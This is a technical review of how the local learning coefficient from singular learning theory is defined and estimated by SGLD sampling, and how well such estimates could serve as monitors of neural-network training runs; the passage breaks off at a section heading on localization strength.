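# Estimating the local learning coefficient to monitor training runs

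## What the local learning coefficient measures and what a training monitor must do

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a neural network at one particular setting of its parameters. It measures how fast the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted difference in loss gets smaller. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Since 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has estimated the LLC throughout training, hoping to detect changes inside a network that don't show up in ordinary performance curves. If the estimates were dependable, engineers could use them to decide which checkpoint to keep, when to abandon a run, and when to pause and look for problems.

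### Losses and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random values and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error, or training loss, on a small batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is roughly a measure of how little probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. Engineers also compute the loss on text kept out of training, which is called the validation loss or held-out loss. A network that has only memorised its examples has a low training loss but a high validation loss. During training, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.

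Large training runs produce many checkpoints. The K2 Team (2026) released six language models with 380 checkpoints in *K2-Horizon*. Of these checkpoints, 68 come from a 375-billion-parameter model whose first stage of training alone covered 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). So there is plenty of material for a tool that computes a number from a checkpoint.

### Regular and singular models

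Parameter count is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity because of the statistical distinction between regular and singular models. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. The second condition means that the Fisher information, a matrix describing how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction, is positive definite everywhere. A straight line fitted by its slope and intercept is a standard example of a regular model. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

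Many neural networks contain units that pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you double the weights going into such a unit and halve the weights coming out, the network still computes the same function. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, considers this kind of freedom boring because it can be seen from the network's design alone. He is interested in the further freedoms that differ between solutions, which make the amount of freedom vary across parameter space. The LLC measures the amount of freedom at one point in that space.

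### The definition by volume

Take a parameter setting w* at the bottom of a dip in the loss. Pick a small tolerance ε and gather up all the settings near w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. They fill a region with some volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero the region shrinks too, and it does so according to a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c depends on the details of the dip and doesn't affect the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the full law, which has an extra factor of (−log ε)^(m − 1), where m is a whole number. In both examples below, m is 1, so this factor equals 1. The loss in the definition is an average over the whole data distribution, which nobody can compute exactly. This is one reason to distinguish the LLC from an LLC estimate, which is the number a sampling procedure returns.

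Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two toy losses, each with two parameters and a minimum at the origin. The first is w1² + w2². The parameter settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. This area is proportional to ε to the first power, so the LLC is 1.

The second loss, w1²w2⁴, is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along both axes. We measure its area inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. If w2 is smaller in size than ε^(1/4), the loss is below ε for every w1 in the square, and that strip has area 4ε^(1/4). For larger w2, w1 has to be smaller in size than √ε/w2², and integrating over those values adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). When ε is tiny, the first term dominates, so the LLC is its exponent, 1/4.

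At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disc takes up less than 0.01 percent of the square, and the cross takes up 19 percent. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the disc's area shrinks by the same factor, while the cross's area shrinks by a factor of about 10.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists rules for combining coefficients that give both answers more quickly. When losses in separate parameters are added, their coefficients add. When the losses are multiplied, the product has the smaller of their coefficients. Since w² has coefficient 1/2 and w⁴ has 1/4, the sum w₁² + w₂² has coefficient 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the product w₁²w₂⁴ has coefficient 1/4.

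The addition rule also explains why the coefficient of a regular model with d parameters is d/2. Close to its minimum, the loss is approximately a sum of d squares, and each square contributes 1/2. Rescaling the squares changes c but not the exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the same value, on the condition that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) has full rank. In a singular model, the coefficient is at most d/2. In Murfet's example, the loss has ten parameters but is a sum of the squares of only eight. The other two can change without affecting the loss, so the coefficient is 4, where a regular model would have 5.

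The number of curved directions does not determine the local learning coefficient. The losses w1²w2⁴ and w1⁴ + w2⁴ both have an all-zero Hessian at the origin, but the first has coefficient 1/4 and the second 1/2. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) base their argument against the older "flatness" measures of complexity on pairs like this.

### Bits, and what kind of complexity they count

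The exponent λ can be read as a number of bits. Singling out a region inside a larger one takes a certain number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, and a region half the size takes one more. Halving an already small ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so locating the smaller region takes λ extra bits. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve a small error, which is one for the disc and a quarter for the cross. A parameter that has no effect on the error adds no bits. In a regular model, halving the error narrows the bowl by a factor of √2 in every direction, which adds half a bit per parameter, for a total of d/2.

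The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures complexity relative to a particular model, which can disagree with the ordinary sense of complexity. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w that blends a simple function, such as copying the input, with a random lookup table. The simple function has weight w⁸ and the lookup table has weight 1 − w⁸. If the simple function is the right answer, the coefficient is 1/2. If the lookup table is, the coefficient is only 1/16, because changing w near 0 barely changes the blend. They suspect that real networks behave less strangely, and they may well be right, but a low LLC does not by itself mean that a network has found a simple or sensible solution.

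### Where the idea came from

Sumio Watanabe worked out the learning coefficient, λ, between 1999 and 2001 as a property of a whole statistical model. It matters because of a theorem about prediction. A Bayesian learner with n data points does worse on new data than the model's best parameter setting would, by about λ/n on average, so a lower coefficient means better predictions from the same data. The theorem applies to learners that average over all plausible parameter settings, but neural networks get their parameters from gradient steps. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link to generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting.

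Lau and colleagues shrank the neighbourhood so that each minimum gets its own coefficient, and introduced a way to estimate it by random sampling in networks too large for exact calculation. They first circulated the work in 2023 under the title *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient* and published it in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

Safety interest in the learning coefficient came from a research programme called developmental interpretability. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks acquire much of their internal structure in sudden transitions, and that quantities such as the learning coefficient could locate them. In the best case, engineers could prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or "abort training when we detect these transitions". Murfet, in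 a comment on the post, called training and test performance "lagging indicators" of a transition, and added that the coefficient had moved earlier in small experiments, but perhaps not early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

One of the possible failures listed in the proposal bears directly on monitoring, because transitions might be so frequent that nobody can tell which deserve attention. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, pointed out that the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning and has no established connection to the gradient methods people actually use. The theory therefore gives a reason to look at the LLC during training but doesn't guarantee what the measurements will show.

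*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (ICLR 2026) supports the premise that the loss hides a good deal. It argues that sudden improvements happen often but go unnoticed because the loss averages everything into one number. But its method splits the loss itself, grouping examples whose losses change together, and doesn't need the LLC. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their evidence of a link between the LLC and development as "suggestive".

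### Three jobs for a monitor

Choosing a checkpoint is the least urgent job. The run is over and the candidates are saved, so a slow measurement does no harm. To help, the LLC would have to rank the candidates by how well they will work in later use more accurately than validation loss and benchmark scores already do. Some teams average checkpoints instead of choosing one. For five of its six models, the K2 Team averaged the parameters of the final checkpoints before going on to the next stage.

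To decide whether to stop a run early, an engineer has to forecast from its first part whether the rest is worth paying for. Existing tools do this fairly well when the loss curve is smooth. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first fifth of real training runs, along with their settings and code. The best model scored 0.66 on loss curves, where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast. An LLC estimate has to improve on such forecasts, since they need only the log.

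An anomaly alert is different again, because it runs continuously and interrupts people. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the K2 family, describes one that monitors the loss. It fires when the loss has stayed above a floor throughout a window of recent steps and has also passed a higher peak, so neither a single bad step nor a stable plateau triggers it. A sensitive tier sends the staff a message, and a stricter tier returns the run to its last checkpoint. Since the loss already shows spikes, an LLC alert would be worth having for changes that the loss doesn't show.

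### Five tests

The first test for any such monitor is whether it adds information beyond the loss. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, applied this test to an alternative family of signals, including RankMe, which measure how many directions a model's internal activations spread across. Three training runs of a small language model each split after 300 healthy steps into one healthy branch and three damaged ones. One damaged branch used a learning rate that was far too high, one repeated the same eight examples, and one switched aggressively to maths problems. The combined monitor and the validation loss both flagged all nine damaged branches within 60 steps. The monitor flagged the damage earlier in one of the nine, by a single measurement interval of ten steps.

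Wang also found that RankMe rose in longer runs on the repeated examples, even though validation loss ended 75 percent above that of healthy runs. A rise in RankMe is usually read as a sign of health. Anyone who sets an alarm on the LLC needs to know which direction means trouble, and theory gives little guidance, since the coefficient is supposed to rise when a network trades simplicity for accuracy.

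Second, the signal has to repeat under new seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Wang's healthy runs differed from one another by more than any single run fluctuated, enough to make a threshold tuned on one or two of them unreliable. An LLC estimate must also repeat under new sampler seeds, because the sampler makes random choices too.

The warning must also come early enough for someone to act on it. When Zhao and colleagues asked forecasters to tell failing runs from healthy ones, the best language models ranked the failing run as more likely to fail in 73 percent of pairs when the failure was 2 percent of the training budget away. When it was 10 percent away, they did so in 61 to 67 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent. The time needed for sampling further delays an alert based on the LLC.

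The fourth requirement is a known false-alarm rate, where a false alarm is an alert when nothing of interest has changed in the run. The rate has to be measured on healthy runs that were not used to set the threshold. When Wang tuned the monitor to give no false alarms on two of three healthy runs, it gave one on the third, whichever run was left out. Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, and the best monitor caught 41 percent of failures, excluding a threshold on the same quantity that had defined many of the failures. If one run in ten fails, that monitor would catch about four of the ten failures in a hundred runs and stop eighteen healthy runs. A team with hundreds of small experiments might accept this, but a team with one enormous run could not, and it would also have hardly any comparable healthy runs for estimating the rate.

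Finally, the monitor has to use little compute compared with training. Each of Wang's measurements took about 7 seconds. At one every ten steps, they took up about 7 minutes of a branch that lasted 9 to 13 minutes, which is acceptable in an experiment but far too much for a production run. An LLC estimate takes many draws, each requiring roughly as much compute as a training step. Measuring less often would reduce the overhead, but every skipped measurement delays the warning.

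## From the definition to an estimate by sampling

A network's low-loss region has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, so nobody can measure its volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead use Bayesian statistics to estimate the exponent λ. Their method perturbs the checkpoint's parameters at random, records the average rise in loss, and multiplies it by a known constant.

### The free energy around a checkpoint

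Take n data points, and write Lₙ(w) for the average loss on them at the parameter setting w. The derivation starts from an integral over a small ball around the checkpoint w*:

Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here φ is the prior, a weighting of parameter settings that the statistician chooses before seeing any data. It does not affect the leading terms below. The integral sums over all the settings in the ball, weighting those that fit the data well far more heavily than those that fit badly. Its negative logarithm, F = −log Z, is the local free energy.

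The volume law gives the size of F. A setting whose loss exceeds the checkpoint's by K has a weight exp(−nK) times the checkpoint's own. It counts almost fully if K is well below 1/n and hardly at all if K is well above it. So Z is roughly exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume of the settings within 1/n of the checkpoint's loss, and that volume is about c · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives

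F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The term nLₙ(w*) measures how badly the checkpoint fits the data, and λ log n penalizes complexity. The logarithm is natural, so log n is about 13.8 for a million data points.

Solving for λ gives (F − nLₙ(w*)) / log n, which Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator. The full expansion of F also contains −(m − 1) log log n, where m is the whole number from the volume law. At a million data points, this term would lower the estimate by 0.19 for each unit by which m exceeds 1. More seriously, nobody can compute F for a large network.

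### A soft pull instead of a hard wall

A ball with a sharp edge is awkward for a sampler, which would have to stay inside it at every step. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian factor that falls off smoothly with distance from the checkpoint. They also put an adjustable weight β on the loss. The result is the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

This distribution favours settings that have low loss and lie close to w*. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the distribution concentrates around the checkpoint. The weight β is an inverse temperature, by analogy with physics. A smaller β spreads the distribution further into settings with higher loss.

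The replacement creates a theoretical problem. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so if γ stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the loss term eventually outweighs the pull, and the distribution moves to the lowest minimum anywhere, however far away. The pull can therefore leave the coefficient unchanged only under some condition on γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that such conditions exist and say that their experiments are consistent with this, but they leave the conditions and the proof to later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use the same pull and acknowledge that it departs from the theorem behind the estimator, which requires a bounded region.

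### From the free energy to an average loss

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) found a way to avoid computing the free energy. Let F(β) be the free energy with the loss weighted by β. It is zero at β = 0 and equals the ordinary free energy at β = 1. Its slope at any β is the average of nLₙ(w) over the posterior at that β. The ordinary free energy is therefore the average of this slope between 0 and 1, and one could estimate it by sampling at many values of β, though this would be slow.

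Watanabe noticed that a single temperature is enough to estimate the free energy. The slope falls steadily as β rises, so by the mean value theorem it equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. This optimal β depends on the unknown data distribution, but it approaches 1/log n as n grows. The average total loss at β = 1/log n is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

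The volume law also explains why λ appears in such an average. If the volume of settings with excess loss below K grows as K^λ, the density of settings at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβK). If t = nβK, the density of t is then proportional to t^(λ−1)e^(−t), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ. So nβ times the mean excess loss is λ, whatever the constant c in the volume law.

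This short argument uses the exact loss over the whole data distribution, and a finite dataset adds noise. Watanabe's main theorem says how much:

average of nLₙ(w) = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n + U√(λ log n / 2) + a bounded remainder

Here w₀ is the best parameter setting for the whole distribution, and U is a random number with mean zero. The variance of U is below 1 if the model can represent the data distribution exactly. In that case, with a million data points, the U term causes a relative error with a standard deviation of at most 2 percent for a coefficient of 100 and at most 19 percent for a coefficient of 1. The remainder's effect on the estimate shrinks only like 1/log n, and log n rises only from 13.8 to 20.7 between a million and a billion data points.

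The theorem has no log log n term, so WBIC overestimates the free energy when m is above 1. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) covers this problem. The omission helps when estimating λ, because λ log n is the only term of interest.

Lau and colleagues use the localized posterior in place of Watanabe's global one, subtract the checkpoint's total loss and divide by log n. That gives the estimator:

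λ̂(w*) = nβ × (mean of Lₙ(w) over the localized posterior − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

For a million data points nβ is about 72,400, so a coefficient of 100 corresponds to a mean rise in loss of only 0.0014.

The theorem subtracts the loss at w₀, which is unknown. Against Watanabe's advice, the estimator instead subtracts the loss at a checkpoint that training may have fitted to the same data. Fitting pushes the checkpoint's total loss below that of w₀. In a regular model with d parameters, the gap averages d/2, which would inflate the estimate by 7 percent at a million data points. Watanabe says that the gap is much larger in singular models and calls the substitution inappropriate there. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice, but saw no harm from it in deep linear networks, which are multilayer networks without nonlinear activations. Watanabe's paper also contains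 a formula that needs no baseline. It divides the difference between the average total losses at two temperatures by the difference between the values of 1/β, so it requires a second round of sampling.

### The SGLD algorithm

What remains is to average the loss over the localized posterior, and stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does this with steps much like those of training. The inputs are the checkpoint w*, the dataset of n points, the localization strength γ, the number of steps, the minibatch size and the step size ε. (From here on, ε means the step size and not the loss tolerance.) The version in Lau and colleagues' pseudocode runs as follows:

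1. Set β to 1/log n, set the working parameters w to w*, and start an empty list of losses.
2. Draw a random minibatch of data.
3. Compute the average loss on the minibatch at w, and add it to the list.
4. Draw a noise vector η with one entry per parameter, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ε.
5. Replace w by w + (ε/2) × [γ(w* − w) − nβ × (minibatch gradient at w)] + η.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
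7. Average the list, subtract the checkpoint's loss on the full dataset, multiply by nβ, and return the result.

The bracket in line 5 is an estimate of the slope of log p(w). Its first part pulls the parameters back to the checkpoint, and its second part moves them towards lower loss. Without the noise η, which keeps the parameters moving, the procedure would be ordinary training with an added pull towards the checkpoint, and it would settle at a single point. Because ε scales both the gradient step and the variance of the noise, the parameter settings visited follow the localized posterior more closely as ε gets smaller, provided the chain is long enough.

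Line 3 uses the minibatch loss in place of the estimator's full-dataset loss, which would be far too slow to compute at every draw. The sampler already computes the minibatch loss to get the gradient, and this loss equals the full-dataset loss on average.

The same shortcut is riskier for the baseline in line 7, because multiplying by nβ magnifies any error in it. At nβ = 72,400, a baseline that is wrong by 0.0001 shifts the estimate by about 7. Lau and colleagues' pseudocode computes the baseline on the full dataset, while the formula in Hitchcock and Hoogland uses only the first minibatch of the chain.

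A chain starts at the checkpoint, where the loss is low, and needs time to spread out. Including this early stretch in the average would make the estimate too small. Lau and colleagues advise discarding it as burn-in and averaging the losses only once they have stopped rising. In their experiments on deep linear networks, they kept just the last tenth of each chain. The pseudocode above omits this step, so the user has to add it.

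Nobody has proved that the procedure works for neural networks. Standard proofs that the draws converge to the intended distribution assume that the step size shrinks during sampling, but LLC estimation keeps it constant. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that proofs of SGLD's convergence also usually limit how fast the gradient can grow far from the minimum. Deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this limit, because the loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland observe that SGLD still recovers useful local information, and they describe why it does as an open problem.

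### Preconditioned SGLD

Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter. The step has to be small enough to keep the sampler stable in the steepest direction, so the sampler moves slowly in flat directions. If the loss is quadratic and the pull is weak, a direction with a thousandth of the curvature takes a thousand times as many steps to settle.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, gave each parameter its own step size by borrowing a rule from RMSProp, a method for training networks. The sampler keeps a running average V of each parameter's squared gradient g:

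V ← αV + (1 − α)g²

The parameter's step size is ε / (√V + a), where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with larger recent gradients therefore take smaller steps. By default, α is 0.99 and a is 0.00001.

Training methods of this kind rescale only the gradient. A sampler must also rescale the noise variance by the same factor, or it would draw from a different distribution. Li and colleagues add a correction term for how the scaling changes as the parameters move. With both changes, according to *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026), the continuous-time process has the same long-run distribution as it does without preconditioning. So preconditioning should change how quickly the sampler explores the localized posterior, but not the posterior itself. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode omits the correction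 term, so this holds only approximately for their version.

The preconditioned sampler is now common. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to agents that learn from rewards.

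Researchers using the new sampler have also moved away from the standard temperature. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates at β = 1/log n, and set nβ to 30 and γ to 300 for all their models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same sampler for a related quantity, treats nβ, γ and the step size as settings to tune. In asymptotic theory, changing β by a constant factor does not change the estimate, because the nβ in front of the estimator cancels the effect. Urdshals and colleagues report that, in practice, the estimates do change with β.

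### What the estimator returns for a quadratic loss

A loss made of simple bowls shows what these settings do, because the average has an exact formula. Suppose that in one direction the loss is ½μx², where x is the distance from the checkpoint and μ is the curvature. The localized posterior for x is proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)x²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The mean rise in loss is ½μ times this variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

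½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

The true coefficient of such a direction is ½ for any positive μ, but the formula gives a value close to ½ only when nβμ is much larger than γ. It gives ¼ when the two are equal and almost zero when nβμ is much smaller than γ.

The table gives values for a million data points, with nβ at 72,400. Its last row covers a direction in which the loss is x⁴.

| Loss in one direction | True coefficient | Estimate at γ = 1 | Estimate at γ = 100 |
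|---|---|---|---|
| ½μx², μ = 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| ½μx², μ = 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.0004 |
| x⁴ | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.22 |

At γ = 1, the estimates in the first and last rows are nearly correct, including the one for the x⁴ direction, which would add nothing to a count based on curvature. But the estimator gives almost no contribution for the direction with a curvature of one millionth, and would need about a billion data points to raise it to 0.49.

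At γ = 100, the x⁴ direction now scores slightly higher than the bowl with a curvature of 0.001, although its true coefficient is half as large. A strong pull can therefore put estimates in the wrong order even with perfect sampling and no noise. This is a problem because researchers often defend LLC estimates by saying that only comparisons matter.

For a loss that is quadratic in every direction, the estimate is the sum of these contributions, which is exactly half of an older quantity called the effective dimensionality. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) defines the effective dimensionality as a sum over directions in which curvatures far above a threshold z count as 1 and those far below it count as 0. Here z is γ/nβ. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the effective dimensionality as the number of directions in parameter space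 that the data determine. A finite LLC estimate is therefore a soft count of constrained directions, and how much curvature a direction needs to count depends on the user's settings.

With Urdshals and colleagues' settings for Pythia, γ/nβ is 10. A direction with curvature 10 would contribute ¼, and one with curvature 0.001 would contribute 0.00005. This may be partly why their estimates are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. The estimates also imply that the samples have much higher loss than the checkpoint. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled losses average 3.3 above the checkpoint's. An increase of that size divides the model's probability for the correct next word by about 28, on a geometric average. This is a very large difference in loss, whereas the definition concerns the limit of tiny differences.

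Experiments on a trained network show a similar dependence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates for the same model under different sampler settings, which changed log-linearly with γ. The paper concludes that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical values, and that comparing them with each other requires identical settings.

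### Where training departs from the theory

The estimator is asymptotically unbiased under its assumptions, meaning that its average approaches the true coefficient as the amount of data grows. Training a large network breaks several of these assumptions.

Most importantly, the checkpoint must be a local minimum of the loss over the whole data distribution. It must also be at least as degenerate as any nearby parameters with equal loss, since otherwise the posterior would yield the neighbour's coefficient. In the middle of a run, the parameters are still changing, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* treats the estimate as an approximation to the true coefficient only near a local minimum. Monitoring mostly uses checkpoints that nobody has shown to be near one.

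The theory also treats the data points as independent draws from one distribution. Words in a text depend on the words before them, and Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. They partly repair it by treating each full context window of text as one data point, which reasonably describes how some pretraining pipelines feed in data. Their framework doesn't address fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

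A more technical condition is relative finite variance. It requires all the best settings in the region to make the same predictions. It also requires a bound on the log of the ratio between the probability the best setting gives to a data point and the probability another setting gives to it. The mean of this log ratio is the other setting's excess loss, and it must be at least some positive constant times the mean of the log ratio's square. In effect, a setting with nearly the best average loss must make nearly the same predictions as the best setting across the data. The condition fails, for example, if a model is too small for its data and two settings tie for the lowest average loss, but one predicts code well and poetry badly while the other does the reverse.

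The condition holds automatically if some setting reproduces the data distribution exactly, or if the model is regular. Watanabe warns that in general it fails when neither is true, which is surely the case for a language model trained on human text. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They generated the training data for their deep linear networks from a network of the same kind, so those networks satisfy the condition. Success on them therefore doesn't show what happens when the condition fails (the results are in "Accuracy where the true value is known").

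The theory also requires the log-probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameters, a condition that units with a kink at zero strictly violate. This is probably the least worrying departure from the theory's conditions. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case.

### Why an unfinished run can give a negative estimate

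The estimate can be negative even though the true coefficient cannot. It is based on the average loss at the sampled settings minus the loss at the checkpoint, so it falls below zero when the sampler finds settings with a lower average loss. This can easily happen in an unfinished run, because the gradient part of each SGLD step continues to train the model.

In the quadratic case, a direction's contribution to the estimate can be negative even when the checkpoint's loss is only slightly above the minimum. With a weak pull, the sampled losses in one direction average about 1/(2nβ) above the minimum, which is 0.000007 for a million data points. The contribution is negative if the checkpoint's loss is higher than that average. For a whole network with a coefficient of 100, the margin is 100/nβ, or 100/72,400, which is about 0.0014. Early in a run, ordinary training can lower the loss by more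 than that in a few steps.

A stronger pull helps by keeping the sampler from moving downhill. In a direction where the loss is linear with slope g, the contribution to the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ, so raising γ a hundredfold makes it a hundred times smaller. Lowering nβ helps even more, because the contribution depends on its square. This is a practical reason for settings like those used on Pythia, but the same settings make the estimator insensitive to weakly curved directions.

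A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but a moderate slope can leave the estimate positive and too low, which is harder to notice. This matters when someone compares checkpoints. If the learning rate drops late in a run and the network settles deeper into its valley, the estimate could rise even if the valley's shape hasn't changed.

Lau and colleagues add that a chain can move into a region of lower loss even from a true local minimum. In their experiments on image classifiers, where they used the same sampler settings for many checkpoints, they removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand. They say these cases were too rare to change the curves. An unattended monitor would need an automatic rule for handling them, and discarding every negative value would leave gaps at the checkpoints where the loss could still fall the most.

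## How the sampler's settings change the answer

An LLC estimate depends on about eight settings. Three of them (the localization strength γ, the inverse temperature nβ and the data) define the localized posterior, so changing any of them changes the number that even a perfect sampler would return. The other settings (step size, chain length, burn-in, minibatch size and number of chains) affect only how close the sampler gets to that number. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) draws this distinction and treats γ as part of what the estimate measures. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many chains are too short to reach the localized posterior.

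### Step size

Lau and colleagues found that the step size ε matters most. If ε is too small, the chain ends before it has spread out, and the estimate is too low. If ε is too large, each step overshoots, so the draws spread too widely and the estimate is too high.

Cai works out the overshoot exactly for a quadratic loss. Take a direction with curvature μ, and let k = nβμ + γ. In the notation of the SGLD algorithm above, a finite step multiplies that direction's contribution to the estimate by

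1 / (1 − εk/4)

The sampler's error in each direction depends on εk, the step size ε times the curvature k of the sampled potential in that direction. At εk = 0.2, the direction's contribution to the estimate is 5 percent too high. At εk = 2 it is double the correct value, and at εk = 4 the chain diverges. As the step size increases, the direction with the highest curvature reaches this limit first.

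Cai also tried eight step sizes on the singular loss u²v², for which the correct answer, allowing for the temperature and the pull, is 0.43. The best step size gave 0.40. A step twenty times larger than the best gave 0.57, and one fifty times smaller gave 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across the five trials. The smallest step, 500 times smaller than the best, gave 3.3. The chain probably started slightly uphill and had no time to come down, which would explain why this estimate was high when small steps usually give low ones. This experiment subtracted the true minimum loss. If it had subtracted the loss at the starting point, as is usual, the same chain would have given a negative estimate.

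Lau and colleagues choose the step size ε using a test from an older method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the error of taking finite steps. SGLD accepts every step, but the user can still compute the acceptance probability, say once every twenty steps, and treat a low value as a sign of numerical error. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping the average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95.

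Their appendix reverses the corrections, advising a larger step when acceptance falls below the range and a smaller one when it rises above. Acceptance approaches 1 as the step shrinks, and the same appendix links low acceptance to numerical error and large steps to instability. The right rule is to reduce the step size when acceptance is below 0.9. Above 0.95, the user can increase it to save computation.

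Two other details in the appendix's formulas need correcting before use. The log-density is missing its minus sign and the term that pulls samples towards the checkpoint, and the ε in the proposal formula corresponds to half the SGLD step size.

The test is strict for large networks. With a million directions of equal curvature, an acceptance of about 0.9 means the estimate is inflated by only about a quarter of one percent. But the test only detects steps that are too large, because a chain that hardly moves also has an acceptance near 1, even though its estimate is near zero.

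### Chain length and burn-in

A short chain gives a low estimate because it has not had time to spread along the flat directions. In the quadratic case, a direction's contribution after s steps is its final value times 1 − exp(−εks), so a direction with k = 1/(εs) has reached 63 percent of its final value.

The table gives this threshold for several experiments by Lau and colleagues. Directions with nβμ far below the threshold contribute little, however weak the pull is.

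| Network | Step size ε | Steps | γ | 1/(ε × steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Deep linear, about 100,000 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Deep linear, about 1 million | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 400 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| ResNet18 image classifier | 2×10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 1,667 |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million | 1×10⁻⁵ | 400 | 100 | 250 |
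| Small language model, 3.4 million | 1×10⁻³ | 200 | 100 | 5 |

The step size falls 25-fold and the chains become five times longer from the smallest deep linear networks to the largest. Lau and colleagues conclude that each model size needs its own tuning, but size is not the only reason for the smaller steps. They also used ten times as much data for the networks with 100,000 parameters or more, which raises nβ about eightfold, and a larger nβ requires a smaller step. Accounting for this leaves only about a threefold fall in step size.

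In the ResNet row, the chain length limits the estimate far more than γ does. The training set has 50,000 images, so nβ is about 4,600. A direction with curvature 0.01 should contribute 0.49, but after 3,000 steps it contributes about 0.013. Raising γ from 1 to 100 would lower the correct value to 0.16, but the contribution after 3,000 steps would still be about 0.013. Someone who varied γ here would see a stable estimate and might wrongly conclude that it is robust. This may be less of a problem for the deep linear networks, because their inputs range from −10 to 10, which makes the loss steep.

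Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. This fits the formula, because a chain still spreading along many flat directions would produce such a slope. Too short a burn-in lowers the estimate, while an overly long one only makes it noisier. In the ResNet experiments, discarding the first 90 percent of the draws left 300.

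Much shorter chains are common elsewhere. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, which estimates the LLC with the devinterp software library, lists 200 to 1,000 draws as typical, after a burn-in of 100 to 500 steps. Because successive draws are so similar, the paper recommends judging a chain by its effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

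### Localization strength and inverse temperature

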